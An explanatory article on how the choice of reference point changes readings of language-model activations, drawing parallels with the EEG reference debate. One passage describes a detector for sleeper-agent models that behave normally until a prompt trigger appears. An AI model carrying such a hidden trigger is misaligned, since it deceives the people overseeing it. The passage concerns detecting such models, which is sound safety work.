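# How the choice of reference point distorts readings of neural network internals

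## What is a reference point, and why does reading activations require one?

A reference point is the point or comparison against which a researcher measures a network's internal activity. Measurements in other sciences need one too. A mountain's height is measured from sea level. A voltage is a difference between two places, and researchers who record brain activity from the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) have argued for decades about where the second place should be. The numbers inside a language model come with no stated reference point. A few lines of code can turn them into lengths and angles without anyone specifying one, so it is easy to overlook that the results depend on it.

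Most of these measurements come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Safety is a large part of the motive. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the uses of this research detecting intentions that do not show in a model's output, such as deception.

### Tokens, layers and activations

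A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In what follows, an activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

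Each layer has two parts, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that works on each token's vector separately and an attention mechanism that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a "query" vector for the token it is updating and a "key" vector for each token it can draw on. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the vector of the token it is updating.

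Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so whatever it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This includes contributions unrelated to the text. If the layers add roughly the same vector to every token, every activation contains that vector. Real models have such shared components, and some are tied to extreme values in a few coordinates (massive activations) and to tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning (attention sinks).

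### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

To find meaning in these vectors, researchers mostly look for directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea to a regularity in the word vectors of older language models: the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same step leads from the male word to the female word in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Its strong form, that all features are directions, has known counterexamples (some models arrange the days of the week in a circle). A great many methods assume the weak form, that at least some features are directions.

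If a feature is a direction d, then the dot product of d with an activation x should measure how strongly x contains the feature. Barez and colleagues define the hypothesis as the claim that this projection approximately measures the feature's strength. The king and queen evidence concerned differences between words, but a projection uses a single activation, so it needs a zero point to measure from.

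A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations with known labels. It computes a score w·x + b, where the vector w and the number b (the bias) come from training, and predicts the property when the score is high enough. Good accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Accuracy also depends on what the probe has to tell apart. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%.

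A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the standard form, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, present it, an encoder computes the feature strengths f and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

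f = ReLU(W(x − b) + e)

x̂ = Df + b

The columns of D are the dictionary directions, each of length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and a feature counts as active when its entry in f is above zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero. The encoder subtracts the vector b and the decoder adds it back, so every entry in f describes how x departs from b. An SAE of this form therefore has its own reference point, b, which it learns in training along with its other parameters.

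### Three points to subtract

Choosing a reference point means picking a fixed vector c and replacing each activation x with x − c. Three choices of c are common.

One reference point is the zero vector, which means subtracting nothing. Researchers use it whenever they compute a length, angle or projection from raw activations. It can also set the bottom of a scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues score SAEs by how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activation, and an SAE that always returns the zero vector scores 0%.

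Another choice is a mean over data. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the mean of the training activations before fitting an SAE, so that its features capture variation around the average rather than the offset all the images share. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), which compares models' similarity judgments with people's, subtracts the mean over its list of words at each layer. The mean therefore differs between papers, depending on the inputs and on which tokens are counted. For example, several public collections of SAEs leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

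The third is the mean of a comparison set. To find a direction for a concept, researchers average the activations on examples of it and subtract the average on other examples. Barez and colleagues describe a detector of this type for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Its builders averaged the activations on prompts in which the model answers yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?", subtracted the average for the answer no, and scored new activations by projecting them onto the difference. The scores separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly.

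Users of an SAE can't always see its reference point. Since W(x − b) + e equals Wx + (e − Wb), anyone who publishes an SAE can fold the subtraction into the encoder's bias. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The developers trained the SAEs on rescaled and shifted activations, then folded both steps into the weights before release. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) reports that no subtraction comes before encoding with these SAEs. That is also correct, because the shift is already in the weights, but a user who feeds in raw activations may think that no reference point is involved.

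### Two vectors, worked through

The choice of c can change how similar two activations look. Researchers usually compare activations by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two-dimensional activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), the dot product is 100 − 1 = 99 and each length is √101, so the cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, and the vectors look nearly identical.

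Subtracting (10, 0), the part that (10, 1) and (10, −1) have in common, leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). These vectors point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. The distance between the two vectors is 2 both before and after the subtraction. Subtracting a different point can give yet another cosine.

| Point subtracted | The vectors afterwards | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.98 | 2 |
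| (9, 0) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1 | 2 |
| (10, −3) | (0, 4) and (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |

The reference point also affects when an SAE feature is active. Suppose a feature has encoder weights (0.2, 1) and no bias. On the raw vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), its inputs are 3 and 1, so it is active on both. After subtracting (10, 0), its inputs are 1 and −1, so it is active only on the first. A feature with weights (−0.2, 1) has raw inputs of −1 and −3, so it is active on neither, but after the subtraction it too is active only on the first. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) generalize this by splitting a feature's input into w·μ, which is the same for every token, and w·(x − μ), which varies, where μ is the mean activation. When the constant part is much larger than the varying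 part, it determines whether the feature is active, almost regardless of the text.

Some real networks resemble the two-vector example, though not all do. Simon and colleagues measure the ratio of the mean's length to the size of the variation around it, which is 10 in the example. They report a ratio of about 15 for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and less than 1 for the language model GPT-2. *Cat, Rat, Meow* warns that moving the origin can change cosine-based results significantly, but reports that subtracting the mean brought only small improvements in most cases.

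The effect is larger when researchers compare averages of many activations. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, sorted activations from a small language model into clusters and found a mean cosine of 0.362 between the cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. They compare the raw figure to the view of a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks average embeddings (vectors that represent texts) over time, and changing the reference point lowered the cosine between consecutive steps from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also uses averages, one for each type of token, and warns that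 without centering the shared offset would dominate every similarity. It makes sense that averages show the effect most, because averaging removes variation but leaves the offset unchanged.

Any two different activations have a cosine of −1 when measured from their midpoint, so we can't conclude that the −1 in the example is the true cosine and the 0.98 an illusion. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves the general case: when K vectors have equal length after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever they encode. The centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero, and expanding that square into dot products gives the formula. When K is large, the average is almost zero, which makes Brzozowski and Chung's 0.002 less informative. They read it as consistent with centres spread evenly in all directions,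 but centres of similar length would give nearly the same figure in almost any arrangement. Their 0.362 is more useful, because it shows that the centres share an offset. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier claims because of this identity, and recommends looking at the spread of the individual cosines instead of their average.

### What a fixed shift changes

Subtracting the same c from every activation leaves some quantities alone:

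- Differences between activations, because c cancels: (x − c) − (y − c) = x − y. The difference between two averages is safe for the same reason.
- Distances, which are the lengths of those differences.
- The covariance, which records how coordinates vary together around their mean. The mean moves by c along with everything else.

It changes others:

- Norms, meaning the lengths of single activations.
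- Cosines between activations, and with them any ranking of "most similar" by cosine.
- The sign of a projection, and the ratio between two projections.
- Whether a feature counts as active, if its weights and biases stay as they were.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, reach much the same division by asking which changes of coordinates leave a quantity unchanged. They list both norm and distance as unchanged by any rigid motion, including shifts, but for norms this is true only of the norm of a difference between vectors. They also explain the condition in the last item. Because w·x + b equals w·(x − c) + (b + w·c), a change in the bias can compensate for a shift. A probe with an adjustable bias therefore loses nothing when the reference point moves, though a probe without one may. The biases of an SAE can compensate in the same way,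 at least in principle.

The sleeper-agent detector's direction is a difference of average activations, so subtracting the same reference point c from every activation doesn't affect it. The detector scores each prompt by projecting its activation onto that direction, so subtracting c changes every score by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of prompts and their near-perfect separation, but a rule such as "raise the alarm when the score is above zero" would flag different prompts.

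Researchers often write that a model represents X strongly. This may mean that the projection onto the X direction is large when measured from the zero vector, larger than on average text, or larger than on some set of examples without X. In the worked example, the feature with weights (0.2, 1) is active on (10, −1) under the first reading and below average under the second. "Twice as strongly" is even more ambiguous because ratios change with the reference point, just as a peak twice as high as its neighbour above sea level is not twice as high above the valley floor. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The reference point belongs on that list too, but "the model represents X strongly" doesn't specify it. Yao and colleagues ask that readers be able to recover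 such choices from the statement of a claim, without reconstructing them from the implementation.

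## What did the reference debate in EEG show?

EEG researchers have argued about their reference point ever since Hans Berger published the first report on human EEG in 1929. A computer can convert a recording from one reference to another, and when researchers repeat the same analysis on the same data with different references, quite a few findings change.

An EEG cap usually holds between 16 and 128 electrodes. In a typical experiment, a person sees or hears a stimulus many times while the electrodes record. Researchers average the recordings around each presentation, which cancels most of the unrelated activity and leaves a short waveform, the event-related potential (ERP). They name its peaks by sign and approximate time, so the N170 is a negative peak about 170 milliseconds after the stimulus. The vertex (the top of the head) and the mastoids (the bony bumps behind the ears) are important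 locations in the debate.

### No neutral place on the body

An EEG amplifier measures the difference in voltage between two electrodes, so the trace for a forehead electrode is the voltage at the forehead minus the voltage at the reference electrode. The trace would show the forehead voltage alone if the reference stayed at zero, but currents from the brain spread through the skull and skin and reach the reference electrode too. Steven Luck, who wrote a standard textbook on event-related potentials, calls this the "no-Switzerland principle": no site on the head or body is electrically neutral.

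In *Which Reference Should We Use for EEG and ERP practice?*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2019) simulate a head with two active sources. At each instant, the voltage is zero along a line across the scalp, but the line moves as the sources change, so no fixed electrode can stay on it. A point infinitely far from the head would be neutral, but Bringas Vega, Nunez and colleagues (2019) note in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that in practice a distant reference acts as an antenna for ambient noise. Researchers have instead tried the ears, nose, chin, jaw and neck, but some of these sites also pick up signals from the muscles and heart.

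The EEG reference is therefore a signal that changes from one millisecond to the next and between experimental conditions, unlike the fixed vector c that researchers subtract from network activations.

### One formula for many references

Let φ be the list of voltages at N electrodes relative to infinity, which nobody can measure directly. Most EEG references subtract one number from all N voltages at each instant, and that number is a weighted average of the voltages themselves. Leaving out noise, the recording v is

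v = Tφ, with T = I − 1fᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of N ones, and f holds the weights, which sum to 1. The common references differ only in f:

- For a single reference electrode, f has a 1 at that electrode and 0 everywhere else.
- For linked mastoids, f has 0.5 at each mastoid and 0 elsewhere.
- For the average reference, every entry of f is 1/N.

Each of these loses one dimension. Multiplying T by the column of ones gives 1 − 1(fᵀ1), which is zero because the weights sum to 1. So if the voltage rises by the same amount at every electrode, the recording doesn't change, and no later processing can recover the rise. The loss is visible in the data. With a single reference electrode, that electrode's channel is a flat line. With linked mastoids, the two mastoid channels are mirror images of each other, and with the average reference, all the channels sum to zero.

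Nothing else is lost, which is why any of these references can replace any other. Suppose a recording already has a reference with weights b, and a researcher applies a new one with weights a. The combined effect is

(I − 1aᵀ)(I − 1bᵀ) = I − 1bᵀ − 1aᵀ + 1(aᵀ1)bᵀ = I − 1aᵀ

The old weights cancel, and the result is what the new reference would have given from the start. Yao, Qin and colleagues call this the "no memory" property. It lets laboratories record with whatever electrode is convenient, often the vertex, and choose a reference for the analysis afterwards. (They advise against joining the two mastoid wires physically during recording, since that makes an electrical bridge between the two sides of the head and can distort the voltages.)

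### Three electrodes

Suppose the true difference between two experimental conditions, relative to infinity, is 2 microvolts (µV) at a frontal electrode, 0 at a central one and −2 at a mastoid.

| Reference | Frontal | Central | Mastoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity (the true values) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mastoid | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Frontal | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Average of the three | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A researcher using a mastoid reference would report a positive effect that is strongest at the front of the head and absent at the mastoid. With a frontal reference, the same data show a negative effect that is strongest at the back and absent at the front. Yet in every row, the frontal value is 2 µV above the central value, which is 2 µV above the mastoid value.

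The average reference is correct here only because the true values happen to sum to zero. If they were (3, 1, −1), the average reference would be wrong by 1 µV at every electrode, and no one could detect the error from the recording, because the lower three rows of the table would be the same.

In EEG, the difference between two conditions depends on the reference because the reference voltage itself differs between them. The mastoid's voltage changed by −2 µV between the conditions, so subtracting it adds 2 µV to the effect at every electrode. For network activations, subtracting the same c from both conditions leaves the difference unchanged.

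Changing the reference doesn't change the shape of the voltage map. Yao, Qin and colleagues compare the reference to a moving sea level, which changes a mountain's height but not its form. However, researchers often test whether the effect at each electrode differs from zero, then map the electrodes where it does. These significance maps do change shape with the reference, because the test depends on where zero is.

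The choice of reference also affects measures that square the voltage. One that researchers often map is power, the average squared voltage of a brain rhythm such as alpha. *Background on EEG references*, in the documentation for the widely used analysis program EEGLAB, notes that an alpha map must have its minimum at the reference electrode, even if a source of alpha lies directly beneath it. Yao, Qin and colleagues compared references on resting recordings from 11 people. Relative to their preferred reference, a left-ear reference shifted the power maps forward and to the right, and linked mastoids shifted them forward.

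### Effects that changed place

In the 1930s, Gibbs, Lennox and their colleagues used linked ears as a reference to study several kinds of epileptic seizure. Their work did much to establish EEG in the clinic. But according to Yao, Qin and colleagues, they failed to locate the origin of what they called psychomotor seizures, because the ear reference distorted the activity of the nearby temporal lobes. This account is retrospective and gives no patient numbers, but the table shows the mechanism. A reference close to the active region removes the activity there and adds it, with the opposite sign, to every other channel.

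In *Why do we need to use a zero reference?*, Tian and Yao (2013) showed that the choice of reference can change where an effect appears on the head. People received sights and sounds together and attended to one or the other. Tian and Yao mapped where the N1, an early negative peak, differed significantly between the two conditions from 170 to 190 milliseconds. The difference was at the front of the head with a mastoid reference, at the back with an estimate of the voltage relative to infinity, and in both places with the average reference. Someone who saw only one of these maps could easily build a theory of attention around the front or the back of the brain.

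### Two names for one response to faces

The best-known case concerns the brain's response to faces. In the late 1980s researchers found a large positive peak at the vertex, 140 to 180 milliseconds after a face appears, and called it the vertex positive potential (VPP). In the 1990s others described the N170, a negative peak low on the back and sides of the head that occurs at about the same time after a face appears. For years the two peaks had separate literatures.

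Rossion and Jacques explain in *The N170* how this came about. Most early studies used a mastoid reference, which sits close to where the negative peak is strongest. Subtracting the mastoid voltage made the negative peak small and the positive one large. The early caps also had few or no electrodes low on the sides of the head. Later groups referenced to the nose or the average, had better coverage, and saw the N170. In their 2015 review, *Brain Signals of Face Processing as Revealed by Event-Related Potentials*, Olivares, Iglesias and colleagues also call the position of the reference the critical difference.

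Joyce and Rossion (2005) tested the explanation in *The face-sensitive N170 and VPP components manifest the same brain processes*. They recorded from 53 electrodes while people looked at faces, cars and words, then converted the data to five references: the average of all electrodes, the mastoids, the earlobes, the nose and a site off the head. As the reference changed, one of the two peaks, the N170 or the VPP, grew exactly as the other shrank. Both peaked at the same moment under every reference and responded in the same way to the experimental conditions, and a single arrangement of current sources could account for both. They concluded that the N170 and the VPP reflect the same brain process.

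The exact trade-off between the peaks is weak evidence for that conclusion. A new reference adds the same number to every electrode, so if it enlarges a positive peak, it shrinks a simultaneous negative one by the same amount, even if unrelated sources produce them. The main evidence is the timing, the shared behaviour and the source model. Rossion and Jacques also report that magnetic recordings, which need no reference electrode, show a response with properties similar to the N170's.

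Some later findings fit less neatly. *Irrelevant task suppresses the N170 of automatic attention allocation to fearful faces* (Dou, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compared responses to fearful and neutral faces in 28 people, using the average reference. Fearful faces increased the N170 in two conditions but the VPP in only one, and the researchers could not explain the mismatch. The missing VPP effect may have been too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. In the condition where both responses changed, the effect was 1.20 µV for the N170 and 0.66 µV for the VPP. In the other condition the N170 effect was 0.63 µV, so at the same ratio the VPP effect would be about 0.35 µV. A conference poster, *Dynamic Faces Distinguish N170 and VPP Activity in Face Perception* (Gaubert, Ceballos and Graham, 2026), reopens the question for moving faces, because brain imaging suggests that moving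 and still faces engage partly separate networks.

A second dispute about the N170 was whether emotional expressions affect it. Rellecke and colleagues, in *Emotion effects on the N170*, noticed that most studies finding an effect had used the average reference, while most finding none had used the mastoids or earlobes. They analyzed the same recordings of 24 people with both the average and the mastoid reference. With the average reference, angry faces made the peak 2.0 µV more negative than neutral faces did (−15.5 against −13.5). With the mastoid reference, the difference was only 0.8 µV (−8.9 against −8.1). Both differences were significant, but in a second experiment the effect was significant only with the average reference.

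The size of the effect at these electrodes doesn't show whether emotion changes the N170 itself. Rellecke and colleagues therefore compared the shapes of the scalp maps after removing differences in overall strength. The map of the emotion effect differed from the map of the N170 under both references, so they concluded that at least part of the effect comes from another response that overlaps with the N170 in time.

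By contrast, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Classification for Single-Trial N170 During Responding to Facial Picture With Emotion* that emotion does affect the N170. In 20 people, they found differences between responses to positive and negative expressions at all twelve electrodes they examined. But we can't tell from voltages at the N170 electrodes whether the N170 itself is larger or a second response is added to it. The two sets of voltages are also hard to compare, because Tian and colleagues estimated voltages relative to infinity instead of using the average or the mastoids as their reference.

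### The case for the average reference

A current source in the brain makes part of the scalp positive and part of it negative. The average reference relies on a theorem that these potentials sum to zero over the whole surface of a sphere made of uniform layers. If a head were such a sphere and electrodes covered it evenly, their mean potential would be a true zero.

Heads are not spheres, and electrode caps cover only the upper part of them. Paul Nunez, a physicist who studies EEG, wrote that the average reference would be the gold standard without the errors from sparse and incomplete coverage, but that this is "only possible in detached heads". Dezhong Yao has since calculated that if the head isn't a sphere, the potentials don't sum to zero even over its complete surface. According to EEGLAB's documentation, caps also put more electrodes over some areas than others, so averages from different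 layouts may not be comparable. A network's mean activation similarly depends on which tokens go into it.

The average reference still has advantages, since it needs no model of the head and doesn't rely on one particular site being quiet. Yao, Qin and colleagues, who prefer another method, accept the average reference as an approximation when the cap has more than 128 electrodes and covers more than the upper half of the head.

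### Estimating a reference at infinity

Yao introduced the reference electrode standardization technique (REST) in 2001. It uses the physics of the head to estimate what the voltages would be relative to infinity:

1. Build a model of the head. This gives a matrix G, which lists the voltage that each possible source in the brain would produce at each electrode, relative to infinity.
2. Apply the recording's own reference T to the model, which gives TG.
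3. Find source strengths that reproduce the recording. Infinitely many sets do, and REST takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, using a pseudoinverse, written (TG)⁺.
4. Multiply those strengths by G to get voltages relative to infinity.

The estimate is G(TG)⁺v. The sources in step 3 can be imaginary, as long as they form a layer that encloses the real ones and produces the same voltages on the scalp.

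Yao, Qin and colleagues show that REST, like the average reference, has the form I − 1fᵀ, and that its weights f come from the head model. It subtracts one weighted average of the electrodes from every channel, which leaves the differences between electrodes unchanged. REST adds an assumption about where zero lies, rather than recovering the lost dimension from the data.

Hu and colleagues made the two assumptions explicit in a statistical framework that covers both methods. The average reference follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that the voltages at different electrodes are independent. REST follows from assuming that the sources in the brain are independent and reach the electrodes as the head model predicts. Neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same currents, so REST's assumption is more plausible, provided the head model is good.

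### Avoiding the question with the Laplacian

The surface Laplacian measures how much the voltage at an electrode differs from the voltages around it. A simple version adds up the four nearest neighbours and subtracts four times the electrode's own voltage:

v(left) + v(right) + v(front) + v(back) − 4v

The surface Laplacian multiplies an electrode's voltage by four and subtracts the voltages of its four nearest neighbours. Adding a constant k to every electrode changes the result by 4k − 4k = 0, so the result is the same under every reference. The Laplacian estimates the current that passes through the skull into the scalp near the electrode, or out of it. Bipolar recordings, which clinicians use to look for epileptic activity, avoid the problem more simply. They record the difference between two neighbouring electrodes, so any common reference cancels.

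However, the Laplacian responds poorly to activity that varies smoothly across the scalp. If the three electrodes in the table are evenly spaced along a line, the one-dimensional version is frontal plus mastoid minus twice central, which is 0 in every row. This result is consistent across references, but it misses the effect because a steady slope from front to back has no curvature. Deep sources produce broad, smooth patterns of this kind, while shallow sources produce sharp local peaks, so the Laplacian is more sensitive to shallow sources. It also amplifies noise at single electrodes and is unreliable at the edge of the cap. Yao, Qin and colleagues advise using it with more than 64 electrodes.

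Advocates of the Laplacian think critics exaggerate the loss. In one comparison of five transformations of the same data, the Laplacian most sharply localised responses to stimuli on one side of the visual field, although all five put the maximum in the same area. One reviewer quoted by Yao, Qin and colleagues recommends using it alongside voltage maps, not instead of them.

EEGLAB's documentation states that there is no best common reference site and that no valid reference is wrong, since each gives another view of the data. The recordings do carry the same information under any of these references, but a claim such as "the effect is at the front of the head" may be true under one reference and false under another.

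### How good is the evidence for REST?

Much of the evidence for REST comes from the people who developed it. Yao and several co-authors of the 2019 review work at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, where they also distribute the software. Two other co-authors, Maria Bringas Vega and Pedro Valdés-Sosa, helped edit the collection of 20 papers on references that *Through a Glass, Darkly* introduces. The results may still be right, but these ties make the choice of test important.

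In simulations, researchers know the true voltages. Hu and colleagues ran the most informative one, generating signals with realistic head models of 89 people and then trying to recover them. When the signals were clean, REST with a simple spherical head model did worse than the average reference. With more noise, at levels REST's developers consider realistic, every version of REST did better than the average reference. Both results are believable, but the simulated voltages come from a head model with separate, uniform tissues, so such tests show how REST would perform on a real head only if that head behaves roughly like the model.

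Nobody knows the true voltages in real recordings, so researchers need a substitute to compare against. Tian and Yao estimated the sources inside the brain, and their estimate agreed with the map from REST. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2017), who also work at the Chengdu university, made a similar comparison in *A Comparative Study of Average, Linked Mastoid, and REST References*. Eighteen people lay in a brain scanner and remembered the colours of two or four discs. The number of discs affected a positive wave after about 300 milliseconds (the P300), but linked mastoids reduced or removed this effect. Whether a disc had moved affected the N1 wave, and the average reference distorted the map of that effect. REST agreed best with the estimated sources and the scanner images.

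Yang and colleagues argue that source estimates are a fair standard for comparison because REST computes its conversion matrix without using the recorded data. This only partly addresses the concern, because source estimation and REST both start from a head model, and both must choose among infinitely many patterns of sources that fit equally well. If they share a mistake, their results could agree because of it. The scanner measurements are more independent, but they track blood flow over seconds, while the N1 lasts a fraction of a second.

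Groups elsewhere report less of an advantage for REST. In Australia, Mahajan, Peter and Sharma (2017) compared three references in *Effect of EEG Referencing Methods on Auditory Mismatch Negativity*. Twelve adults heard a repeated 1,000 Hz tone with an occasional higher one, which produces a negative response called the mismatch negativity. The researchers expected REST to show most clearly how this response depends on the size of the change in pitch, but all three references gave the same result. The response came sooner for large changes than for small ones (153 milliseconds against 184 with 64 electrodes), and its strength didn't depend on the size of the change.

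The strength of the response varied a great deal with the reference. At a frontal electrode, with 64 electrodes in the analysis, the response averaged −3.39 µV with linked mastoids, −2.25 µV with REST and −1.67 µV with the average reference. When the researchers used only 16 electrodes, the REST average shrank to −1.80 µV and the other two hardly changed. The brain activity was the same in both analyses, so REST's estimate of "infinity" had changed with the number of electrodes. With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a small influence of the reference on the pitch effect, but it does show that a finding can hold across references even when the choice of reference doubles the size of the response.

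*Influence of EEG References on N170 Component in Human Facial Recognition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used public recordings of 16 people to compare responses to intact and scrambled faces. The significance maps from REST and the average reference were 83% similar, with effects at both the front and the back of the head. The mastoid map showed an effect only at the front and was less than 40% similar to either. Wang and colleagues recommend both REST and the average reference, and their data give little reason to prefer one over the other.

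At an electrode low on the back of the head, however, the researchers report a significant difference between intact and scrambled faces with the mastoid reference. That difference is 3.71 µV, larger than the 3.29 µV with REST, which is hard to reconcile with a mastoid map that shows nothing at the back. The similarity figures may partly reflect how the researchers set the threshold for significance.

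The papers in the collection edited by Bringas Vega and colleagues report similarly mixed findings. Several favour REST. Trujillo and colleagues, however, preferred the Laplacian for measuring the complexity of resting activity, and Wong and colleagues preferred it for tracking how people switch between tasks. For children with cochlear implants, Liang and colleagues recommended either the mastoid on the side opposite the implant or the average reference. Olejarczyk and colleagues compared REST and the average reference with a Laplacian-type measure, which doesn't depend on the choice of reference. Unexpectedly, the average reference agreed with this measure better than REST did, possibly because the cap had few electrodes. The editors conclude that REST was superior in many situations but not in others, and that experiments still need to be designed to find out when one reference works better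 than another.

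## Which components do a language model's activations share, and where do they come from?

EEG researchers can't observe the voltage that all their electrodes share, because every recording removes it. With a language model, researchers can read every activation directly, measure what the activations have in common and trace it to particular layers and weights. They have found three things that often occur together and are easy to confuse:

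- A coordinate offset: a few coordinates are large on nearly every token, whatever the text.
- Massive activations: a few coordinates are extremely large, but only on a few tokens, usually including the first.
- Attention sinks: many attention heads give much of their attention to one token, usually the first, whatever it means.

Coordinate offsets and massive activations are values within the activations, but an attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, so it cannot be subtracted from an activation vector.

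Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few coordinates of GPT-2's activations are extremely large. Xiao and colleagues identified attention sinks in 2023, and in 2024 Mingjie Sun and colleagues described massive activations and found them on the same tokens as the sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks, which also occur on background patches in image models. Much of the work from 2026 is about how these phenomena form and whether one causes another.

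### Telling them apart

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined four large models on the same texts. They call the coordinate offset a "residual sink".

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Coordinate offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | yes | yes, above 1,000 in coordinates 1806 and 1423 | yes, in coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | yes | yes |
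| Qwen3-Next | weak | none prominent (maximum 38.5) | yes, in coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | none on real tokens | none | yes |

Qwen3-Next uses learned gates to scale attention output, and GPT-OSS's attention heads have a learned sink, so no real token has to serve as one. Both changes weaken or remove sinks and massive activations, but the coordinate offset remains. In Qwen3-235B, coordinate 1423 has both an offset and a massive activation, which helps explain why people confuse the two.

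The offset seems to depend on normalisation. Before each attention step and each MLP, most current models apply RMSNorm, which rescales the token's vector to a standard length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. One very large coordinate makes the vector longer, so all the others end up smaller after rescaling. Qiu and colleagues trained a model that replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each coordinate separately. Its largest activation was 73, compared with about 6,000 in the ordinary model. They also found that RMSNorm's learned weights for the offset coordinates are tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. A coordinate that dominates a researcher's raw data may therefore contribute almost nothing to the next layer's input.

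A coordinate that is large in absolute value on every token may not show up in the mean vector. Qiu and colleagues rank coordinates by average absolute value, so a coordinate that is 30 on half the tokens and −30 on the rest would rank as high as one that is always 30. Subtracting the mean would remove the constant coordinate but leave the one that changes sign unchanged.

Massive activations cause a different problem, because the mean vector alone can't distinguish a large value on one token from a constant offset on all of them. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 on the first token of a 64-token text and 0 on the other 63. Its mean is 15.6, and subtracting the mean leaves the first token at 984 and moves the others from 0 to −15.6. A constant offset of 15.6 would have the same mean, but subtraction would remove it completely.

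### How a massive activation forms and disappears

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, tracing massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. It counts each layer's attention step and MLP as separate blocks, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Massive activations appear at | They disappear at |
|---|---|---|---|
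| Llama 2 7B | 64 | block 4 (MLP of layer 2) | block 62 (MLP of layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | block 14 (MLP of layer 7) | blocks 70 and 72 (MLPs of layers 35 and 36) |

The MLPs in these models compute two sets of weighted sums of the input. They pass one set through the SiLU function, multiply the two sets entry by entry, and take weighted sums of the products to get the output. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. If SiLU left every number unchanged, each output coordinate would be a weighted sum of products of two linear functions of the input, and so would be quadratic in the input.

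For the coordinates that become massive, Sun and colleagues found that a single input direction s dominates this quadratic function. Let h be the input after RMSNorm, whose length is √d for a vector with d coordinates. Then

output ≈ λ(s · h)² = λd cos²θ

where θ is the angle between h and s, and λ is a number that is unusually large for these coordinates. The square makes the MLP very selective. A token whose cosine with s is 0.6 gets an output 400 times as large as a token whose cosine is 0.03. The affected coordinates all have nearly the same s, so they become massive together and in nearly fixed proportions.

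The residual stream then carries the large values forward. Blocks in the middle of the model add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates, so the values hardly change. Near the end, one or a few blocks output values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which brings the sum back to the normal range. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations are therefore present at layer 16 but not in the output of the last layer. The pattern is different in models that mix ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes spikes before attention in these models, with plateaus between them.

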